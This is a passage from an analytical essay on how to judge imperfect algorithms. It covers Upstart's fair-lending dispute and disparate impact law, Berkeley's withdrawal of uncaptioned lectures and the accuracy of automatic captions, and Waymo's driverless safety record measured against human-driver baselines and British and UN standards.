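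But a loss can be real and still too small to matter. The monitor built a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative to it. On loans from the same years as the training data, the alternative was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of the five portions. (The monitor had used some of the later data to design the alternative, so this wasn't a clean test.)

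A lender that follows Upstart's approach and accepts no loss in performance will also rarely adopt a fairer model. Developers tune a model to do as well as possible on a chosen measure, so a fairer one will often do slightly worse on that measure. Relman Colfax warned that testing for fairer models could become "window-dressing". Challengers to election maps now face a similar obstacle, because the Supreme Court requires their alternative to achieve the state's goals just as well.

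It would be clearer to decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable. Some lenders already do this, for example by refusing a drop of more than 5 percent in a standard measure. To prevent baseline drift, the limit should apply to the total loss across all updates, not to each update separately.

Upstart agreed to search for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below 0.90. But because of the cost, it planned to use its newest search method mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, so how hard it looked would still depend on the four-fifths figure. It also proposed a program of cheaper loans for disadvantaged applicants, which the monitor and the two advocacy groups decided they couldn't endorse.

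### Testing whether a fairer algorithm exists

Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, designed a statistical test for the third step of a disparate impact case. An analyst first chooses a measure of accuracy and a measure of fairness. The existing algorithm is *fairness-improvable* if some other permitted algorithm meets three conditions:

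- accuracy for group 1 is more than (1 + *a*₁) times its present level;
- accuracy for group 2 is more than (1 + *a*₂) times its present level;
- the gap between the groups is less than (1 − *d*) times its present size.

If *a*₁, *a*₂ and *d* are all zero, the new algorithm must be more accurate for both groups and have a smaller gap. If *d* is 0.5, it must remove more than half of the gap. A negative *a*₁ or *a*₂ allows some loss of accuracy. For example, −0.05 allows a loss of up to 5 percent.

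An analyst who tries hundreds of algorithms on the same data will probably find one that looks better by luck. To prevent this, the analyst splits the data at random, uses the first part to find a promising candidate, and uses the second to compare it with the existing algorithm. The candidate has to meet all three conditions on the second part.

A single split of the data can also show an improvement by luck, and an analyst who wanted to prove discrimination could keep splitting until one did. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the attempts were independent, 14 attempts would probably produce at least one. The analyst therefore repeats the procedure several times and takes the median of the *p*-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if the candidate were no real improvement. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, the median has to be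 below 0.025.

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to software that a hospital used to choose patients for extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score based on predicted medical costs, and the hospital automatically enrolled the top 3 percent. The data covered 48,784 patients, 5,582 of them Black. The researchers measured accuracy in each group by the average number of chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had the following year, and unfairness by the gap between the two averages.

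In the first split, the Black patients selected by the software had an average of 6.33 illnesses, compared with 5.14 for the white patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be selected. An algorithm that predicted illness instead of cost raised the averages to 7.44 and 7.35, cutting the gap from 1.19 to 0.09. Over seven splits, the median *p*-value was 0.0001. Further tests showed that the hospital could reduce the gap by 64 percent without selecting patients less accurately in either group.

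This isn't a strict improvement, because the program had a limited number of places and some healthier patients would have lost theirs to sicker ones. The finding also depends on the hospital's aim. When the researchers measured accuracy by patients' medical costs, the test no longer showed that an improvement was possible. The hospital would have a much better defense if it could persuade a court that its legitimate aim was to find expensive patients.

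The test compares a system with what is achievable, rather than with the status quo or a fixed threshold. A mediocre model therefore can't pass just because traditional lenders are worse, and no model has to meet an impossible target. But the standard is only as demanding as the search for alternatives. When the test finds no improvement, the data may be too limited to prove one, or the analyst may have missed a better algorithm. Lenders who run the search themselves have little reason to look hard. The standard also sets no minimum, so a bad system passes if nobody can find a better one.

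The test would not have settled the dispute over Model 2, because an analyst using it must first choose how much accuracy loss to allow, and Upstart and the monitor couldn't agree on that. Model 2 was less accurate overall, so it would almost certainly have failed if no loss was allowed, but it might have passed if a small loss was.

### The law in 2026

Federal regulators have since stopped asking lenders for this kind of search. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules, guidance and enforcement. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact, and deleted contrary language dating from 1977. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that most of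 the about 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

The rule took effect on July 21. It also restricts special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, the kind of program Upstart had proposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that even before that date, the CFPB had told Congress it was looking only for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

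Lenders still have reasons to test for disparate impact. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the law. Lenders also remain liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). The Fair Housing Act mainly covers home loans, so state law matters more for personal loans like those on Upstart's platform.

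The Justice Department has taken a similar position on employment. On June 9, 2026, its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion on whether disparate impact liability under Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, is constitutional. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, take it as a sign that the administration will no longer pursue disparate impact claims. The opinion isn't about credit, and a later administration could reverse it. Title VII also remains in force, so workers can still sue. Illinois, by contrast, has made it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers.

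### Do algorithms face a harder test than people?

Kim and Eisler argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than it suits people, though many legal scholars think existing civil rights law is a poor fit for algorithms. A manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on mood or time of day, whereas an algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone. An investigator can run the algorithm on thousands of applicants and compare the results by race without understanding how it works inside. Human judgment is also opaque, and nobody can run it again with one factor changed.

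Two cases illustrate the difference. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that women suing Wal-Mart could not sue as a class, because thousands of managers had made their own decisions and the women had not identified a common way in which the managers decided. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a continuing lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, a federal judge allowed a nationwide collective action in 2025, describing the software as a "unified policy".

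Kim and Eisler attribute the lack of successful lawsuits against algorithms to missing information. Rejected applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler want investigators to be able to send in fictitious applicants. They also want companies that use algorithms to report outcomes by group, and they want regulators to have the right to audit those outcomes. They concede that fixing a disparity may mean redesigning an algorithm with race in mind, which the Supreme Court increasingly treats as unconstitutional.

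The Upstart case supports them on the first step, since the monitor found a disparity that no rejected applicant could have seen. They are too optimistic about the third, where they expect that testing each alternative and measuring the difference will make it easier to prove that a fairer one exists. The monitor measured Model 2's loss of accuracy to a tenth of a point, but Upstart still disagreed about whether that loss was acceptable. By then Upstart was also using a different model.

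Critics object that algorithms have to pass tests that human decision-makers don't face. Zhang made this objection about demands for explainable AI, and Huber made it about new technology more broadly. Upstart's experience gives the critics some support. The monitor chose 0.90 as its trigger partly because models are easier to adjust than human judgment, so a disparity that prompts a search at a lender using software might not prompt one at an employer relying on interviews.

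Upstart's arrangement with the CFPB also had drawbacks. Its second no-action letter required Upstart to notify the CFPB of significant changes to its model before making them, and to research less discriminatory alternatives. In 2022, Upstart wanted to change the model quickly because credit markets were volatile, but the CFPB wanted time to review the changes. Upstart asked to end the arrangement, as Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022) describes.

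Kim and Eisler's own argument implies that the critics are partly right. If discrimination is easier to prove against software, a lender can reduce its legal risk by leaving decisions to loan officers, even if they discriminate more. This is a reason to examine human decisions too, but algorithms should still be tested just as much, because a correction to a model reaches every later applicant at once. Kim and Eisler would require outcome reports only from companies that use algorithms, which would widen the difference in legal risk. Relman Colfax, Upstart and the advocacy groups instead recommended public data on all consumer credit, similar to what mortgage lenders already report. Regulators could then compare Upstart's treatment of Black applicants with that of real lenders, including those that rely on loan officers, instead of with a hypothetical model that Upstart built.

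## University lectures withdrawn because their captions fell short

In March 2017 the University of California, Berkeley, began removing more than 20,000 free recordings, mostly lectures, from public view, after the federal government found that people with hearing, vision or manual disabilities couldn't fully use much of its free online material. An institution that gives something away can respond to a fairness rule by stopping, whereas Upstart kept lending throughout its dispute with the monitor because lending was its business.

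### The complaint and the findings

In 2014 the National Association of the Deaf complained to the US Department of Justice after failing to persuade Berkeley to make its free material accessible. One member, Stacy Nowak, taught communication at Gallaudet University and wanted to use a Berkeley journalism course in class. Another, Glenn Lockhart, handled communications at a national center for deaf education and had tried to take Berkeley's courses in that field.

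The Department of Justice's *The United States' Findings and Conclusions Based on its Investigation* (2016) reports that 75 of the 543 videos investigators could identify on Berkeley's main YouTube channel had captions made by a person. Many of the rest had only YouTube's automatic captions, which the investigators judged inaccurate and incomplete. They also sampled 99 lectures on iTunes U, Apple's service for university recordings, and found that none of the videos had captions.

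Investigators reviewed 16 of Berkeley's free online courses in 2015 and found that none was fully accessible, with problems that went beyond captions. In one lecture, a professor pointed to an image and discussed its structure without describing it, so blind viewers missed part of the explanation. Some graphs used colored lines that people with low vision couldn't tell apart. Many course documents had formatting that screen readers, the programs that read text aloud, couldn't read properly.

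### What the law required and what Berkeley chose

Under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), state and local governments, including state universities, must give disabled people an equal opportunity to benefit from their services and must communicate with them as effectively as with everyone else. This is close to a parity standard, so a public body can't defend an inaccessible lecture as better than no lecture.

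The law has two exceptions. A public body doesn't have to do anything that would cause a *fundamental alteration*, meaning a change in the basic nature of the service, or an *undue burden*, meaning excessive financial and administrative difficulty. The body must prove that an exception applies. Its head, or someone the head appoints, must consider all the resources available for the program and put the reasons in writing. Even when an exception applies, the body must provide as much access as it can without causing such an alteration or burden.

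Captions don't change what a lecture is, so Berkeley's stronger argument was that they cost too much. The Department of Justice concluded that the university had established neither exception. It told Berkeley to make its online content meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard that the university's policy had already adopted, and to compensate the people it had harmed, but it didn't ask Berkeley to take anything down. The department offered to negotiate an agreement and said it might sue if negotiations failed.

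Berkeley itself raised that possibility two weeks later. In a statement quoted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2016), the university said it would have to take "extremely expensive measures" to keep the material public, and that its first obligation was to its enrolled students. On March 1, 2017, it announced that it would move the recordings behind a campus login. Ravipati (2017) reported two further reasons in *UC Berkeley to Restrict Access to Course Capture Videos, Audio Lectures*: much of the material was three to ten years old and little used, and Berkeley wanted to stop pirates from profiting from it.

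A campus spokesperson said captioning would cost $1 million or more and that people watched the older videos for less than eight minutes on average, according to a news report in the UCLA Faculty Association's *More MOOC problems* (2017). For 20,000 recordings, $1 million is $50 each. That would be hard to call an undue burden for a large public university, though describing the visual content for blind viewers would have added to the cost. Berkeley could also have started with the most-watched recordings. Captioning the top tenth would have cost about $100,000.

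Berkeley had stopped releasing new lectures to the public before the government reported its findings. In 2015 it announced that, to save money, it would give new recordings only to enrolled students (reproduced in Hack Education, 2015). Staff were publishing nearly 4,500 lecture videos a year and spending about 15 minutes on each, or roughly 1,100 hours. The investigation was already under way and may have influenced the decision, but Berkeley gave only budget reasons. The ADA is therefore a much better explanation for the loss of the old lectures than for the loss of the new ones.

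Under the law, Berkeley could fix the recordings, prove that fixing them would be an undue burden, negotiate for more time, or stop offering the recordings to the public. Courts have generally let governments equalize access by withdrawing a benefit from everyone, and Berkeley chose this option, which was the cheapest.

### Who lost access

On one reading, the withdrawal was plain leveling down, because it took the lectures from hearing viewers and gave deaf viewers nothing. The outcome mostly supports this reading, though volunteers limited the damage. Archive Team, a group that preserves disappearing websites, worked with others to copy nearly all of the material to the Internet Archive, a free online library, according to its *UC Berkeley Course Captures*. Hearing viewers who knew where to look could still watch the lectures. Berkeley can't take credit for that, and a less famous university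 might not have attracted such help.

The withdrawal left disabled people worse off than before. Blind people had been able to follow much of a lecture by ear, and the American Council of the Blind (2017) raised concern about the withdrawal on the day it began. Some of the removed lectures probably had good captions, since Berkeley's staff had captioned 75 of the videos that investigators identified. Deaf viewers also lost an institution they could ask for captions. In April 2017 Inside Higher Ed published an open letter from disability advocates, who wrote that the copying of the lectures had put everyone "back to square one with inaccessible content", now outside Berkeley's control.

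The advocates rejected the claim that disability law had forced the removal. They had never wanted the lectures taken down, and they said that Berkeley had been offered more time to make them accessible. Their argument supports a second reading, in which the real failure was that Berkeley had published inaccessible lectures for years, against its own policy, because nobody made it stop. If the government excuses such material whenever it is better than nothing, a university has little reason to caption new lectures as it makes them, which is when captioning costs least.

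This account of how the backlog arose is sound, but the pressure took effect slowly. The Department of Justice's *Complaint Pursuant to the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2022), with which the government finally sued, reports that more than 20,000 videos on Berkeley's public YouTube channels still had no captions or only automatic ones when the government checked again in 2021, five years after its findings. Berkeley had withdrawn its old lectures but kept publishing other videos without proper captions.

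### What the 2022 agreement achieved

The two sides settled the lawsuit immediately through the Department of Justice's *Consent Decree* (2022), which a court approved on December 2, 2022. Berkeley disputed the findings and admitted nothing, but agreed to make its free courses and new recordings accessible within nine months and most of its existing recordings accessible within three years.

Advocates can fairly cite the decree as evidence that access was achievable, since a university doesn't normally sign a court order it expects to break. But the decree didn't require Berkeley to caption everything at once. Berkeley could leave a YouTube video alone if it had fewer than 750 views and had been up for more than two years, unless somebody asked for access. Berkeley had 14 days to deal with such a request, or 28 if it needed longer. It didn't have to correct poor color contrast in old videos,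 which can't be done after recording, or add audio descriptions that YouTube couldn't support. The undue burden exception still applied.

The decree, whose term was due to end in June 2026, also required Berkeley to make a good-faith effort to fix an item that someone complained about "rather than remove the content from public access". Berkeley had already withdrawn the lectures in 2017, before the decree. Because the decree covered only publicly available material, the university could keep them behind the login without captions. The decree therefore supports the second reading for the material that Berkeley kept public, and the first reading for the material that it had already removed.

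### The current rule for public bodies

In April 2024 the government adopted a general rule so that public bodies would no longer have to work out from broad principles what an accessible website is. The rule requires them to meet WCAG version 2.1 at Level AA, the middle of three levels. The government chose Level AA because Level A leaves out important protections, such as minimum color contrast, and some content can't meet Level AAA.

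Level AA requires captions on recorded and live video, and audio description on recorded video. Captions must convey speech and any other sounds needed to understand the video. The guidelines don't set a maximum number of errors. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes them, advises that automatic captions don't meet accessibility requirements unless someone has confirmed they are fully accurate.

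The rule was due to apply to larger public bodies from April 24, 2026, but four days earlier the Department of Justice postponed it by a year in *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026). Bodies serving at least 50,000 people now have until April 26, 2027, and smaller ones and special districts until April 26, 2028. Nordqvist (2026) gave the same dates in late November in *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software*. A state university is classed by the population of its state (Federal Register, 2024), so Berkeley falls under the 2027 deadline. The government may still propose changes to the substance of the rule. Until the deadlines arrive, the older duty of equal access still applies.

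The postponement saves public bodies an estimated $2.8 billion over ten years, but the government said it couldn't calculate what disabled people would lose. Its earlier analysis had put the rule's benefits at about $4.5 billion a year on average, even with the later deadlines. An estimate that counts the savings but not the harm can't show that the delay was worthwhile.

An exception for archived material could prevent another case like Berkeley's. A public body doesn't have to bring a recording up to the standard if it made the recording before its deadline, keeps it only for reference, research or recordkeeping, stores it in a separate archive section, and doesn't change it. It usually still has to provide access on request. The government's fact sheet, *New Rule on the Accessibility of Web Content and Mobile Apps* (2024), gives the example of a city that captions an archived video for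 a deaf person who asks. Berkeley might have kept its old lectures public under this exception, though a lecture that people still use to learn statistics may not count as "only for reference".

The rule also covers material behind a login, and the government dropped a proposed exception for certain course content. A university can therefore no longer avoid captioning an old lecture by restricting it to the campus. If the lecture doesn't qualify as archived, deleting it may be the cheapest way to comply.

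### How good automatic captions need to be

Four deaf people who have taught at the California School for the Deaf explained in the 2022 Department of Justice complaint why they avoided Berkeley's automatically captioned videos. The captions had no punctuation and didn't show who was speaking. Andrew Phillips, who is also a lawyer, noted that writing "Iraq" for "Iran" can change the meaning of a sentence. Michael Sidansky, who teaches English, said the captions harmed students still learning to write it. Jeff Bibb said accuracy matters so much because deaf people get their English mainly from text.

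They were describing an older technology. Current speech recognition can add punctuation and label speakers, and it makes far fewer mistakes. How many mistakes are acceptable is a separate question, and the usual measure doesn't answer it. The *word error rate* is

(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S* is the number of words the software got wrong, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words the speaker actually said. A lecturer who talks for 50 minutes at 150 words a minute says 7,500 words. An error rate of 5 percent means 375 mistakes, or one every eight seconds. At 1 percent there are 75, or one every 40 seconds.

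Some wrong words make a lecture harder to follow than others, but the formula counts "Iraq" for "Iran" the same as "a" for "the", and a dropped "not" as a single error. It usually leaves out punctuation and speaker labels, two of the things the teachers asked for. Software with a low average error rate across a whole campus may also do badly in organic chemistry, or with a lecturer whose accent was rare in its training data.

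In its 2021 case against Berkeley, the government counted videos with automatic captions together with videos that had none and treated the audio in all of them as inaccessible. Its case didn't rest on error rates. When it postponed the web rule in 2026, it wrote that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale", but cited no tests of captions. That statement covers everything from equations to the structure of PDF files, and the most specific warning the government had received, from a congressman, concerned science and mathematics materials. Transcribing clear speech is much easier than making a page of equations work with a screen reader, so the statement is weak evidence about captions.

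### Progress without compliance

Imperfect AI captions are usually better than none. A deaf viewer who gets 98 percent of the words can follow most lectures and may notice when something is wrong, but has no easy way to catch errors that look plausible, such as a wrong dose or date. Flawed captions may also be of little use to a student who needs the exact wording or is learning English from them.

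Automatic captions don't count as compliance until someone has checked them. The law compares what deaf and hearing viewers get, and captions with a wrong word every 40 seconds give deaf viewers a less accurate version of the lecture. Checking becomes cheaper as the software improves, because a person has to correct a few words instead of typing the whole lecture. Berkeley's $1 million estimate is therefore a poor guide to what the same work would cost now.

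Better captioning software also makes withdrawing lectures worse for deaf people than it was in 2017. They can now follow an uncaptioned lecture by running the software on their own phones or computers, but not if the university has deleted the video. Anyone with the software can now caption the copies that volunteers saved.

An interim standard could require a university to put machine captions on every recording immediately, label them as unchecked, and give viewers a simple way to report errors. Staff would then correct the captions in order of need, starting with new courses and the most-watched recordings, and meet individual requests within two weeks, as Berkeley agreed to do. Where a mistake could be dangerous, as in medical instructions, they would check the captions before publication.

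The university would also have to measure whether the captions work. It could check a sample from each subject, count errors that change the meaning separately from trivial ones, and include deaf reviewers. The decree similarly required Berkeley to hire an independent auditor whose team included disabled people experienced with assistive technology. A more direct test would give deaf and hearing viewers the same quiz after a lecture. If deaf viewers who read the captions score clearly lower, the captions aren't yet good enough, even if their word error rate is low.

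Disability advocates have good reason to fear that an interim permission would become permanent. A university that is allowed to publish unchecked captions indefinitely has no more reason to correct them than Berkeley had before 2014. The permission would need an end date for each kind of recording, after which the full standard applies, and the university would have to publish how much of its backlog remained. A deadline alone may not be enough, since the government has already postponed its own deadline.

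## Driverless cars: how much safer than which driver?

As with captions, people disagree about whether to introduce imperfect driverless cars now and improve them in use, or wait until they are nearly faultless. A driverless car's mistake can kill someone, but delay can also lead to deaths because people go on driving in the meantime.

### RAND's case for an early start

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated how many deaths such a delay might cause. They compared letting consumers buy driverless cars once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Their model projected road deaths in 500 possible futures, which differed in how fast the cars improved, how fast people adopted them, how much people drove and how much safer ordinary cars became.

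RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of US driving after 40 years, and save about 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, sales begin in 2040 with cars that are already nearly perfect. These cars spread faster but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The early start saved more lives in all 500 futures over the long term, and in most of them over the short term.

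Very little of this benefit comes from the first cars. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If cars that were 10 percent safer did 5 percent of the driving, they would prevent about 185 deaths a year. Cars that were 90 percent safer and did 80 percent of the driving would prevent about 26,600. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how much sooner an early start would bring much safer cars into wide use. Kalra and Groves expected a large effect, because the software improves with miles on the road. But developers also learn from simulations and from test cars supervised by humans, and the more they can learn that way, the less a strict rule slows them down.

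Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right policy was probably somewhere between the two extremes. So far the damage has been narrower. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, describe two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless programs. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car run by the company Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Their competitor Waymo kept expanding. (Kalra's husband had co-founded a driverless vehicle company, Nuro. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the report.)

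### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
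|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% |

The injury figures include people outside the Waymo car, and all the figures include crashes that other drivers caused. The human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven, which Waymo weights toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure, because a federal study estimated that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82.

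Three serious crashes is a small number, so chance could have affected it. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85 and 99 percent. The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance. About 15 percent of the time, they would have had none.

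These figures come from the company, but they rest on crash reports that it has to file with the government and that anyone can check. In a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh and colleagues checked the years 2021 to 2024 by a different method, reading the reports and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had, with a confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage figures. Its results also suggest that the cars are safer, although this method can't show how often they crash.

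Teoh and colleagues had data on too few crashes to say much about pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher than the human rate, but that estimate was based on three crashes, and the confidence interval ran from 62 percent lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's newer figures, from more than five times as many miles, are much more favorable.

Both comparisons leave out freeways and don't adjust for time of day. None of the cities gets much snow. Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. But an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes also fell by 82 percent, so empty seats can't explain most of the difference.

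Rates per mile also don't show what happens to total harm if people travel more. That depends on how much human driving the driverless cars replace, so Waymo uses the wrong calculation when it argues that it would have to increase all driving by more than 80 percent to cause a net rise in crashes. At the rates above, 100 Waymo miles carry about the same risk of an injury crash as 18 human miles. If those 100 miles replace more than 18 miles of average human driving, injury crashes fall. A taxi service that replaces car trips easily meets this condition, even if its cars drive long distances empty between passengers, but one that mainly takes passengers from trains might not.

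### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it says it hasn't driven far enough to compare them reliably. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is

*e*^(−*rm*).

This chance drops to 5 percent when *rm* is about 3, so a fleet has to drive about 3/*r* miles without a fatal crash before anyone can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below *r*.

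In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. To rule out a rate that high, a fleet needs about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 215 million miles with one, even if another driver caused it. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its first 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have had a one in three chance of doing the same. To meet RAND's strictest standard, a fatal crash rate at most a tenth of the human rate, a fleet would need about 1.4 billion miles without a fatal crash.

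RAND's lenient standard is harder to verify than its strict one because a 10 percent improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. Doing so takes about 270 expected fatal crashes. At the human rate, that requires about 12 billion miles of driving, 45 times what Waymo has driven. Injury crashes are far more common, so 72 million miles would be enough to detect a 10 percent drop in those. A regulator who wants to approve cars that are only slightly safer therefore has to judge them by injury crashes and assume that fatal crashes will fall too.

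For Waymo, that assumption is reasonable but unproven. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo was in three serious crashes, so at most three were fatal, not counting any crash for which it couldn't get a police report. But average drivers would have been in three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 percent of the time by chance. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But the simulations covered only crashes that humans had, so they would miss ways that software might kill people but human drivers rarely do.

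### Which driver?

All these comparisons use the average driver, and the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and half of those crashes involve impaired or distracted drivers, who account for a tenth of the miles. The other drivers then have about 2.2 crashes per million miles. A driverless car with 3 would crash 25 percent less often than the average driver and 35 percent more often than a sober, attentive one. If it replaced taxi drivers who were nearly all sober and attentive, it would increase crashes.

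Waymo tests its software in simulation against a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. It can't calculate a real-world crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. Researchers have published some crash rates for ride-hailing drivers, whom robotaxis most directly replace, but Waymo says no public source gives their rates for a wide range of crash outcomes.

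Better data exist on modern safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Compared with all drivers, Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Compared with drivers of newer cars with modern driver assistance, it had 86 percent and 90 percent fewer, respectively.

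The choice of baseline probably matters little for Waymo's overall injury record, because a careful driver would have to be more than five times as safe as the average driver to match it. But if a new company's cars are only somewhat safer than the average driver, the baseline could determine whether those cars are allowed on the road.

### The British and UN standards

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for deciding which driverless vehicles may use the roads. The principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and the roads safer with them than without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) asked for comments on ten draft principles. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament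 that it would receive a final version in 2027.

A car can meet either aim without meeting the other. The hypothetical car with 3 injury crashes per million miles would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it would be less safe than a careful driver. A car as safe as a careful driver could still make the roads more dangerous if it drew enough people away from trains.

Britain would turn away some real improvements by requiring both. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that advise on law reform, had also considered requiring cars to match a driver who never causes an accident, or only to be safer overall than the average driver. The government notes that average drivers include people who are drunk or distracted. It also rejects anything higher than "careful and competent", because nobody has defined such a standard, it would go beyond international rules, and the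 extra requirements would delay cars that could save lives. The same argument about delay applies to the government's own standard, since a car that is better than the average driver but worse than a careful one could also save lives. The government says its standard strikes a balance but doesn't estimate how many people might die because of the wait.

The government also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. Crashes are so rare that trials in Britain are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, police data are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures arrive only after the cars are on the road. Officials will instead look for behavior typical of careful drivers, such as anticipating hazards. The government assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will also be as safe. This assumption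 is the weakest part of the plan, because software could do well on every test an examiner thinks of and still fail in a situation that no human driver would find difficult. The government would have to catch such failures through monitoring, on which it must report every year.

"Careful and competent" can also mean quite different things. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining it as driving well enough to start training as a driving examiner, a much higher standard than being sober and attentive. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) told the British government in *Automated vehicles* (2025) that careful human driving should be "a floor, not a ceiling", because the cars have better sensors and never lose concentration. RoSPA also wanted the government to treat it as a harm if people give up walking or cycling because they are afraid of the cars, even though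 this would appear as an improvement in the crash figures.

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must undergo safety audits, test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring it after release.

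The human comparison is a relative standard, while the ban on unreasonable risk is closer to an absolute threshold, although it contains no number. Manufacturers have to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Waymo builds its own by going through the possible hazards and setting criteria for each. Under a rule like this, a car that is safer than human drivers overall can still fail because of one hazard that its maker should have controlled.

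### What an average can hide

The safety engineer Philip Koopman has long argued that being safer than human drivers on average isn't enough. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make driverless cars "safe", and Waymo doesn't claim that it does.

One of Koopman's concerns is that total harm can fall while pedestrians face more of it, which raises the moral question of whether a gain for some people can justify a new risk to others. An average could easily hide this. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes. If they had done so in 186, twice the human figure, and Waymo's record were otherwise the same, it would still have had 65 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Counting each kind of road user separately can help reveal the problem. Waymo does this, and its results so far are good for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The British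 draft also tells officials to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group, which would still permit some increase. But collecting enough data takes longer for smaller groups, and Waymo's summary has no separate figures for children or wheelchair users.

Koopman also argues that a good record doesn't excuse reckless driving. Someone who has driven for thirty years without a crash still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus. Defenders of a statistical standard can reply that a driver who gets a ticket is punished for one act and stays on the road. If a company's car drives recklessly, a regulator can likewise fine the company and order a repair without withdrawing a service that prevents injuries.

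Faults that a whole fleet shares are a harder problem. A software update can give every car in a fleet the same fault, whereas one person's mistake doesn't spread to thousands of other drivers. A safety record built up mostly under older versions also can't show that the newest one is safe. The usual reply is that a company can correct thousands of cars within days, which nobody can do with human drivers.

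### The school bus recall

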